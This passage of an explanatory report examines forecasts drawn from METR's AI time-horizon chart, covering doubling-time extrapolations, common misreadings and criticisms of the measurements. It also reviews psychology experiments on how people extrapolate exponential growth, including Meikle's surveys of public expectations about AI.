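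The recent speed-up may not extend to such work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so developers can more easily train models by rewarding correct answers.

### Extending the line

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be:

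H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

The table starts from a horizon of five hours and applies four of the doubling times that METR has published.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours | 238 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 50 hours | 508 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours | about 1,470 hours |

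In two years, the time horizon would grow to about a third of a working month if it doubled every seven months, and to three working months if it doubled every 3.6 months. METR counts a working month as 167 hours.

An error in the starting horizon matters much less. Growing from five hours to 167 takes about five doublings, or 35 months at the slower rate and 18 months at the faster one. If the true starting horizon were ten hours, the wait would be one doubling time shorter. Two forecasters whose estimates of today's horizon differ by a factor of two may therefore make closer forecasts than two who agree on that horizon but start the trend line in different years.

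Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and projected a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in mid-2029. They noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach one month around September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and around June 2028 if it doubled every seven months.

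When METR published its first chart in March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. At a seven-month doubling time, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, far short of the 27 that METR has now measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) said that the doubling time might have dropped to four months in 2024, and a forecaster who used that figure would have predicted 32 hours. Neither comparison is exact because the tasks changed in the meantime, but a forecaster who trusted the seven-month trend would have expected too little progress, as would one who extended the ECI trend in a straight line.

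*METR Time Horizons*, one reader's public response to the January 2026 update, calculates that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The reader took this as a sign that artificial general intelligence was a median of three years away, but expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. This is one self-selected enthusiast who had followed the chart for some time, and without an earlier forecast for comparison, we can't tell how much the update changed their timeline.

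### How people misread the chart

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes excitement and unease each time METR updates the chart. The New York Times has compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped inspire calls to slow AI development. Almost everyone in AI forecasting knows the chart, and some forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, have publicly revised their timelines.

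In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called the METR time-horizon chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR telling the magazine that people were reading too much into it. No survey appears to have measured how common each misunderstanding is, so the evidence comes from people who keep having to correct them.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. Many readers mistake it for the length of time a model can work on its own, but a model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Each task must also be a connected piece of work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

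Others apply the time horizon to all kinds of work. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objected in 2025 that social media posts made claims about tasks in general, which METR's paper had not done. One of the paper's lead authors addressed the same error in a note METR published in January 2026. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. The author estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

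Even within software, the horizon depends on whose completion times are used. METR's human testers started each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' performance was consistent with the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon could therefore correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the code well.

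The third common mistake is to treat the horizon as the length of task a model can do reliably. A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter. The failures are concentrated in some tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

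Some work can be delegated to AI only if its success rate is 98% or more. The curve for the invented model above would put its 99% horizon at about 18 seconds, but the curve is unreliable that far out. The lead author estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks. According to the note, doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can take over, because failures on longer tasks tend to be more complex and take people longer to resolve.

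All three mistakes can make AI look closer to replacing workers than the data show. Someone who corrects one of them might reasonably lengthen their timeline, even though the trend hasn't changed.

### Disputes about the measurements

The top right of the chart matters most for a forecast, but it has the least evidence behind it. The original set had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more. Using that set, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of that length and narrowed the interval, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

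Long tasks are scarce partly because they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

The lead author replies, in the note for METR, that the slope matters more than any single horizon. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even sizeable errors at one end barely change the slope. This argument works well for the long-run trend. The horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes). If o3's true horizon were half as long, the doubling time over that period would be only about 9% longer.

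It works less well for the recent trend, which covers a much shorter range, from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months. That is fewer than five doublings, so if the 27 hours should really be 13.5, the doubling time rises from 4.2 months to 5.3. Part of this caveat appears in the note, which credits METR's Tom Cunningham with the point that systematic errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

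*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis from November 2026, examined the human times more closely. It allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that few people tried, and tasks whose lengths METR had guessed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

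Both results make sense on a logarithmic chart. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the whole line without changing its slope, so a forecaster would expect any given milestone 1.2 doublings sooner, or about four months at the current rate. The slope could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

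Statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned the chart's vertical axis. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Their version also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did, with much of the gain coming from models whose horizons lay between 2 and 15 minutes.

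This does not overturn the exponential trend, and the two statisticians say they do not challenge it. Their analysis also gives each model an overall ability score, and once rescaled, those scores almost match METR's original horizons. The chart may thus be a better picture of ability than of human working time. But the same finding should make forecasters less confident. Nobody knows whether tasks get steadily harder for AI as they lengthen to 100 or 1,000 hours. There could be another flat stretch, which models would cross quickly, or a steep one, which would slow them down.

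Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Without such a scale, "exponential" and "hitting a wall" may describe the measure more than the AI. A forecaster who only wants to know when AI will complete month-long software tasks does not need equal steps, but does need the time-horizon trend to continue, and the chart gives no reason why it should. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, treats horizons as useful descriptions of results on one benchmark, not as a model of how AI solves problems.

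The trend might also level off. A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning fits the data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens. METR rejects such fits because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because early data barely constrain where an S-curve will flatten. On a standard sigmoid with ceiling K, the growth rate at horizon H is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − H/K). If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, about six working months, growth at a horizon of 27 hours would have slowed by less than 3%, and the doubling time would have risen from 3.6 months to 3.7. If it were 10,000 hours, or five working years, growth would have slowed by 0.3%, and no existing measurement could distinguish the two cases.

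Some sigmoid curves already don't fit the data. A quantity that follows a sigmoid can at most double after the midpoint. If the midpoint had come with Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR now puts at 5 hours 20 minutes, horizons could not have passed 11 hours, as they since have.

Other forecasters expect the line to bend upwards, because an AI that could do any task a person can would have no limit on its time horizon. The METR paper's lead author accepts that argument but warns that there is little data on how sharply the line would bend. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the single number that controls the bend can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

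### Disputes about real work

Some critics argue that the chart should not change anyone's forecast. By Bayes' rule, they are right only if the chart would have been equally likely whether or not AI was getting better at the work the forecaster cares about. There is a serious argument that this is nearly true. Developers can train AI on any task that a computer can score, so horizons could rise quickly on METR's tasks while AI made little progress on work that nobody can score automatically.

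Some criticism of the chart draws on METR's own results. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" common in real work, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

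METR can reply that success rose at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If that trend holds, messiness delays AI without stopping it. But even METR's messier tasks were scored automatically, so they only partly test the critics' worry. For a forecaster who wants to know when AI will write most routine software, an update of zero looks far too small. The chart is much weaker evidence about when AI will choose good research directions, and the poor results on judgement in November 2026 are a reason for caution. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America on the update, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

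Records of AI use inside companies offer a more direct comparison. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes research tasks for their own staff. At an 80% success rate, time horizons on the METR scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the METR-style estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam gives this as 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes. Naam concludes that people who have relied on the chart should lower their expectations.

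For the METR side of this comparison, Naam used horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores rather than METR's own measurements, so an error in the conversion would affect every ratio. The choice of 80% also matters, because staff sometimes give AI tasks that nobody could complete as described. If a fifth of tasks were like that, even a perfect AI would barely reach 80%. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

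If the gap is real, a factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings. Horizons on real work would then trail the chart by about a year and a half if they also double every 3.6 months, or by about three years if they double every seven months. Either lag would substantially change the forecast of someone who expects transformative AI by 2028, but would matter little to someone who expects it in the 2040s.

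Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart's extrapolations predict. If that continued, the real-world line would have a different slope, and the chart would be a poor guide to dates. But with a 3.6-month doubling time, a horizon would grow by a factor of only 2.2 in four months, and METR's own estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. If OpenAI's estimates are no more precise, it will take several more rounds of data to show whether the gap is widening.

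## Experiments on how people extend a growth curve

Forecasting from METR's chart requires extending a growth curve past its last data point. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested how well people do this, using money, epidemics and abstract series of numbers rather than AI.

Some of the findings probably apply to AI charts. A person who misreads an axis, or adds where they should multiply, is likely to do so whatever the numbers represent. The size of the errors is less likely to be the same. Participants often had to answer by intuition, whereas someone making a serious AI forecast can use a ruler and a calculator. Many of the experiments also ran in March and April 2020, when the news was full of exponential growth. They mostly asked for a number on a given day, which is only one step towards an AI timeline.

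### Exponential growth bias

*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* follows Stango and Zinman in defining exponential growth bias as a tendency to "linearize" exponential growth. People with this bias treat a quantity that grows by a constant percentage as if it grew by a constant amount.

Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every period. It gains 100 in the first period, so someone who extends the growth in a straight line will add another 100 every period.

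| Periods | True value | Straight-line guess | Guess as a share of the true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 600 | 19% |
| 8 | 25,600 | 900 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 1,100 | 1.1% |

The error from extending exponential growth as a straight line increases over time. If METR's best time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach a working year (about 2,000 hours) in 22 months. Someone who instead added 27 hours every 3.6 months would expect that to take 22 years.

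Most people fall somewhere between the straight line and the true curve. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set out two formulas for this. Levy and Tasoff treat a person's guess as a weighted average of the two:

guess = w · s(1 + r)^t + (1 − w) · s(1 + rt)

Here s is the starting value, r is the growth rate per period, t is the number of periods and w is the weight on the true curve. In the simplest version of the other formula, which goes back to Wagenaar and Sagaria, the person multiplies as they should but with too small an exponent:

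guess = s(1 + r)^(βt), with β between 0 and 1

The two formulas imply different errors in timing. When a quantity doubles every period, someone with a w of 0.5 soon guesses about half the true value, so they expect each milestone roughly one doubling time too late. Someone with a β of 0.5 expects every milestone to take twice as long as it will.

Early experiments supported the second formula. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, found that people don't continue a series more accurately when they see more of it. In the earlier experiments they describe, β was typically below 0.2. At 0.2, a person treats a series that doubles every period as if it doubled every five periods. People made the same proportional error whether they worked forward year by year or went straight to the final year. Wagenaar and Timmers took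 this as evidence that people use the correct rule with the wrong numbers.

People predicted exponential growth more accurately when it was shown as a series of falling numbers. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), the best quarter of participants who saw growth in this form predicted it correctly. A similar experiment on AI might show the falling price of a fixed amount of AI work instead of the rising amount of work that a dollar buys.

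In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) judged a seminal early study of how lay people extend exponential growth to be seriously flawed, even though researchers were citing it more and more. The figures from the 1970s are therefore a weak guide to the size of the bias, but newer experiments have also found it.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. So people can misjudge exponential growth even when it has already happened.

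### Growth rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele tested whether the wording of a growth rate affects people's estimates of growth. In late March 2020 they told 227 students, mostly at Swiss universities and none studying science or engineering, about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. They asked the students to estimate the number of cases 30 days later by intuition, without calculators. They gave a random half the daily growth rate and the other half the doubling time. The students also estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the disease from a faster growth rate to a slower one.

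| Question | True value | Median answer, given growth rate | Median answer, given doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the disease | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

When people were given growth rates, the first two medians were not far above straight-line guesses of about 3,600 and 8,600. Giving them doubling times brought their answers much closer to the truth, probably because they could count doublings instead of doing a hard calculation. At one doubling every three days, 30 days contain ten doublings, and most people can double a number ten times, at least roughly.

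The improvement can also be measured in time. At the faster rate, the disease reaches 15,000 cases on about day 12 and 256,000 on about day 24, so the median student was about 18 days behind the true curve when given a growth rate and six days behind when given a doubling time. An AI timeline is a forecast of a date, so this lag may be a better guide to the possible effect on timelines than the shortfall in cases.

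Even when given doubling times, 67% of students guessed too low for the faster disease, compared with 90% of those given a growth rate. Most students in both groups knew about the problem. When Schonger and Sele asked how other participants had answered, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group said the others had guessed too low. Warning readers of an AI chart about exponential growth bias might therefore do little on its own.

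METR already reports its trend as a doubling time, but other AI trends are usually reported as yearly multiples. Training compute, for example, grew sixfold a year during the period Merali studied, which is a doubling about every 4.6 months. For growth rates given as modest percentages, Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, which is to divide 72 by the percentage to estimate the doubling time. Growth of 9% a day means a doubling about every eight days.

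### Graph scales and short lessons

LSE's *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020) describes an experiment that gave one group a linear graph and another a logarithmic one. It concludes that the public understands logarithmic graphs poorly. By contrast, the economist Irving Fisher, who campaigned for logarithmic graphs in 1917, wrote that the scale "never misleads" once one is accustomed to it.

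Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found the opposite when they asked for forecasts. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of made-up epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. After a short briefing on logarithmic scales, each person saw 20 graphs, which varied in scale (linear or logarithmic), growth rate and the range of the vertical axis. People guessed too low on linear graphs, especially when the axis ran up to 10,000, which flattened the curve. The range of the axis made no difference on logarithmic graphs. Estimates from logarithmic graphs were close to correct when cases grew by an average of 31% a day, and at 34% they were still better than estimates from linear graphs. At 36% to 38%, they were clearly better only than estimates from linear graphs with the axis up to 10,000.

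*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at two universities in Vilnius that explains much of the disagreement. The researchers randomly gave 95 students of languages or computer science either a linear or a logarithmic graph of invented COVID-19 cases in three countries. The students answered three questions about what the graph showed and two about what would happen next.

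Students read linear graphs much more accurately than logarithmic ones. When asked for the number of cases on a given day, 86% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 42% of the logarithmic group. On the logarithmic graph, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which means about 300, but many students answered 500. When asked which of two periods had the larger increase, 52% of the logarithmic group said the increases were the same, because the distances on the page were equal.

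The logarithmic group, however, did better at predicting which of two other countries the Czech outbreak would come to resemble. In that group, 96% answered correctly, compared with 60% of the linear group. Both groups did badly when asked for the number of Czech cases on day 10. The correct answer was 640. In the linear group, the average guess was 282 among language students and 414 among computer science students. The logarithmic group guessed too high, and the estimated gap between the scales (756 cases) implies an average of about 1,100. The two groups were therefore off by roughly the same factor, in opposite directions.

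A reader of METR's chart could make both kinds of mistake. They might see that the trend is steady but miss how much larger each step is than the one before. They might also follow the line to the right point but misread its value on the axis.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues then gave the same students a two-slide lesson. The logarithmic group learned that each labelled mark was ten times the previous one and that the smaller marks were unevenly spaced. The linear group learned to compare the size and timing of the outbreaks. Both groups saw the graph again with extra labels and gridlines, and could change their answers.

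The lesson helped computer science students more than language students, although the two had done about equally well before it. In the logarithmic group, the share who read the day's cases correctly rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students and from 50% to 58% among language students. In the linear group, the average forecast for day 10 rose to 615 among computer science students, close to the correct 640, and to 406 among language students.

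But every student took the lesson, so there was no comparison group, and some might have improved just by looking again. The new labels and gridlines could also have helped without any teaching. The experiment shows that people can correct these mistakes within minutes, but it doesn't show that the slides caused the improvement or that the improvement lasts.

Working through the steps of the calculation also seems to help. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Lammers and colleagues had some participants estimate an epidemic's growth through a series of intermediate sums. This reduced the bias and led to more support for social distancing than in a comparison group. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* reports that the choice of axis did not affect support for confinement. Making people do the arithmetic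 may affect their attitudes more than changing the axis does, though the two studies differ in other ways too.

According to ScienceAlert, Reimers and Harvey found in 2023 that people forecast lower sales when shown a bar chart than when shown a line or point graph of the same data.

### Trends that speed up

Exponential growth bias concerns growth at a steady rate, but growth rates can change. In *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations*, Ostinelli and Luna (2024) studied how people revise a forecast after an unexpected event, such as a sudden rise or fall in carbon dioxide emissions that changes the pace of global warming. They found that people give less weight to how much a trend can speed up than to how much it can slow down. They call this *acceleration neglect* and attribute it to a naive understanding of physics, particularly momentum.

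Acceleration neglect could cause large errors in forecasts of exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years. Lengthening the doubling time to two years reduces that growth to fourfold, a quarter as much, while shortening it to six months raises it to 256-fold, 16 times as much. Someone who assumes the two changes have equal and opposite effects would already underestimate the faster growth, and acceleration neglect would lower their estimate further.

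AI forecasters faced this kind of problem in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models and the ECI trend steepened. A person with this bias would have kept their forecast too close to the old trend after hearing about the new models, though nobody appears to have tested this with AI news. People can also underestimate the effect of a slowdown. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, the median student who saw growth rates thought that cutting daily growth from 26% to 9% would prevent 8,600 cases, when it would have prevented nearly a million.

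### Curves that flatten

Real exponential growth eventually slows, so a format that helps people continue a curve can lead them to continue it for too long. *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) is an unusually good test of this because its questions were about a real epidemic that was starting to slow.

Around 27 March 2020, Fansher and colleagues gave Americans five weekly totals of US COVID-19 cases and asked them to forecast the totals three, six and nine days ahead. Each participant was randomly assigned to see the figures as a line graph with a linear scale, a table or a paragraph of text. The researchers repeated the experiment with newer figures on 7 April. They analysed answers from 770 people in the first study and 802 in the second. They excluded 400 people from the first study for giving impossible answers, mostly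 totals lower than the number of cases already shown.

The table below gives average forecasts for nine days ahead. The last column shows what would have happened if cases had kept growing at the rate between the last two figures participants saw.

| Date of forecast | Actual cases | Graph | Table | Text | Last growth rate continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 March | 341,000 | 263,000 | 281,000 | 278,000 | 769,000 |
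| 7 April | 678,000 | 807,000 | 718,000 | 796,000 | 976,000 |

People forecast most accurately from tables both times, but the advantage over graphs was small, about 0.05 standard deviations. Graphs made people slightly more confident, by 2.5 to 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, even though their forecasts were less accurate. In a third study, 442 people saw the same two sets of figures for an unnamed country. Tables again led to the most accurate forecasts, but graphs raised confidence only for the later figures.

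People guessed too low in the first study and too high in the second. Fansher and colleagues attribute the change to the shape of the data, because the later figures were closer to a straight line. The third study reproduced the pattern. *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension*, a 2026 review, describes the same general tendency to underestimate growth that is faster than linear and overestimate growth that is slower. The review also finds that extra data points usually help, but Wagenaar and Timmers, who tested only exponential series, did not find this.

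As the last column shows, every group forecast fewer cases than steady exponential growth would have produced, including the groups that guessed too high. Their forecasts were biased if the aim was to continue the curve, but they were far more accurate than an exact continuation, which would have been too high by 126% in March and 44% in April.

Psychologists call this habit of flattening a trend *trend damping*. In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) ask whether it might be an adaptation to the real world rather than a mistake. Many trends that begin exponentially level off, so someone who always expects a little less growth than the curve implies will often be right.

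No experiment has compared all the formats at once. For a curve that stays exponential, doubling times improved numerical answers the most. Logarithmic graphs helped people recognise where a curve was heading, although in the Vilnius experiment they also led to overestimates. Tables did slightly better than linear graphs, but Fansher and colleagues did not compare tables with logarithmic graphs. Linear graphs were best for reading values already on the chart.

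The formats that work best for steady growth are also the riskiest when growth is about to slow. A doubling time can lead readers to keep doubling, and a straight line on a logarithmic graph can lead them to extend it. Even in Schonger and Sele's slower epidemic, which never flattened, the median student given a doubling time guessed slightly too high.

One partial safeguard is to look at how the rate of growth is changing. In *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, Boz‑Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024) showed people pairs of graphs with straight, flattening or exponential curves and asked them to choose between the two based on where the curves were going. People who focused on the rate of increase chose correctly more often. Asking participants to make a short-term forecast first also improved their choices, but asking them to read values off the graph did not.

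This advice helps only once a slowdown has begun to show in the data. A forecaster who damped the ECI or METR trend would so far have done worse than one who extended it, because both trends have sped up. Damping would be an advantage for an AI trend that was about to level off.

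## Meikle and Bonner's experiments on AI and growth rates

People who underestimate exponential growth in savings or epidemics may underestimate it in AI too. Meikle (2018) tested this idea in six studies in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation in business administration at the University of Utah. Meikle proposes two reasons why people expect too little of AI. Exponential growth bias may leave them unaware of how fast AI is improving. They may also refuse to accept where the improvement leads because of *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to reach conclusions one would like to be true.

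*Unaware and Unaccepting*, a six-page article Meikle and Bonner published in Technology, Mind, and Behavior in 2024, returned to the same two biases. A University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, describes two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the release, people rejected unpleasant implications of fast progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, which matches the dissertation's fourth study. But the release also gives a sample question that appears in none of the dissertation's six studies, so the article seems to contain some new material. The question asks people to imagine that AI equals human intelligence in 20 years and to say how positive they feel about that future.

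All participants in the dissertation's six studies were in the United States and took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They earned between 10 and 30 cents per study, so they had little reason to think hard about their answers. Meikle finished the work by March 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out.

### What people expected of AI in 2017

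In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or when they had first done so. Participants could also answer "never". According to Meikle, computers had already done four of the tasks.

| Task | Year first done | Median answer | Answered "never" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
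| Correctly identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

Whether computers had succeeded at another four tasks was a matter of judgement. These included translating as well as a person and writing news articles that readers could not tell from human ones. The median answers ranged from 2025 to 2030, and 15% to 30% of people said never. The last four tasks were clearly beyond the computers of the time. The median answer was 2030 for hosting a game show and 2050 for organising a fundraiser, while most people thought a computer would never write a blockbuster screenplay (52%) or found a religion (73%).

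Many participants evidently did not know what AI could already do, but this doesn't show that they had misjudged a growth curve. They were not shown a trend, and someone who had missed the news about poker would have given too late a year however well they understood exponential growth. The errors may also be smaller than they look. All the median years end in 0 or 5, so "2020" may have meant little more than "about now". The largest error was on identifying types of cancer, and it is questionable whether computers could already do this. The dissertation's main example is a television interview about IBM's Watson, which suggested the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases, but suggesting treatments is a different task.

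Meikle expected the public to have longer timelines than AI experts, and tested this with 388 new participants. Some forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The others forecast when a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, meaning that a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell whether it is a person. Meikle compared their answers with two earlier surveys, one of 170 AI experts and one of 21 people at a 2009 AI conference.

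| Milestone | Chance of reaching it | Public's median year | Experts' median year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence | 50% | 2040 | 2045 |
| High-level machine intelligence | 90% | 2055 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 50% | 2030 | 2040 |
| Turing test | 90% | 2050 | 2075 |

The public expected both milestones sooner than the experts did, the opposite of what Meikle had predicted. Meikle did not have the experts' individual answers and so could not test whether the differences were due to chance. The experts also answered between 2009 and 2013, before several of the successes in the first study, and might have given earlier dates in 2017.

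Even so, members of the public often did not know what computers could do in 2017, yet they gave even odds of human-level machines by 2040. This result fits the theory poorly, because if people made timelines by extending a growth curve too slowly, their dates should have been late. Knowledge of AI's present abilities and expectations about its future seem only loosely connected.

In a smaller comparison, the public forecast slower progress than an expert did, as Meikle expected. In a pilot study, 100 people gave a median of 2055 for when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, had told Meikle that it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. The year 2025 has passed with people still doing most of the driving, so the public's later date may turn out to be the better forecast.

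### Faster growth and longer periods

Meikle next measured exponential growth bias directly by asking each of 455 people to imagine depositing $1 in a bank that paid a fixed yearly return of 10%, 25%, 50%, 100%, 250% or 500%. They saw example balances for each of the first few years, then guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years without a calculator or scratch paper.

Meikle reports the median size of the error. Most people guessed too low, so subtracting that error from the correct balance gives a rough idea of a typical guess.

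| Yearly return | Correct balance, year 20 | Typical guess | Correct balance, year 40 | Typical guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $6.73 | $3 | $45 | $12 |
| 25% | $87 | $21 | $7,523 | $50 |
| 50% | $3,325 | $40 | $11.1 million | $135 |

At a growth rate of 10%, 61% of people guessed too low for year 20 and 79% did for year 40. At rates of 50% and above, more than 90% guessed too low for both years. Meikle concluded that people are less accurate at higher growth rates and over longer periods.

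The typical guess fell from about 45% of the correct balance at the slowest rate over 20 years to about 0.001% at a 50% return over 40 years. The errors also grew in dollars, but that would happen even if everyone always guessed exactly half the correct balance, because the correct balances get so much larger.

Measured in years, however, the typical guess for year 20 did not consistently fall further behind as the growth rate rose. At 10%, the typical guess was $3, a balance actually reached after about 12 years, so the guess was eight years behind. The lag was about six years at 25%, 11 years at 50% and six years at 100%. Over 40 years, the lag did increase with the growth rate, at about 14, 22 and 28 years for the three rates in the table.

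METR's time horizons have recently been growing by about 900% a year, faster than any rate Meikle tested. But people who forecast AI from a chart usually look much less than 40 years ahead, and Meikle acknowledges that they don't have to rely on intuition.

### When people choose the growth rate themselves

In the fourth study, 802 people supplied their own assumptions about AI, and the survey worked out what followed from them.

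The survey defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals and asked how humans and computers compare. Participants could say that either was a hundred, a thousand or a million times more intelligent than the other, but not that the two were about equal. The survey then asked how much more intelligent computers become each year. A participant might answer, for example, that humans are one thousand times more intelligent than computers and that computers become 50% more intelligent each year.

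The survey then extended that growth for 50 years. Growth of 50% a year multiplies computer intelligence by 1.5^50, or about 638 million. Because humans started with a thousandfold lead, computers would end up about 638,000 times more intelligent than humans, which the survey rounded to 600,000. The participant read that this conclusion followed from their own two answers, then rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7.

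Other growth rates lead to very different statements from the same starting point.

| Yearly growth chosen | Result after 50 years |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | Humans about 600 times more intelligent |
| 25% | Computers about 70 times more intelligent |
| 50% | Computers about 640,000 times more intelligent |
| 100% | Computers about 1.1 trillion times more intelligent |
| 250% | Computers about 1.6 trillion trillion times more intelligent |

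A second group answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Meikle reasoned that people want to be competent and powerful, so they would resist the idea of computers overtaking humans more than the idea of computers overtaking chimpanzees.

Agreement averaged 4.29 in the human group and 4.54 in the chimpanzee group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Among the 318 people who chose growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

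Both groups averaged slightly above the midpoint of 4, so they leaned towards accepting the implications. The people asked about humans accepted them a little less readily than the people asked about chimpanzees did.

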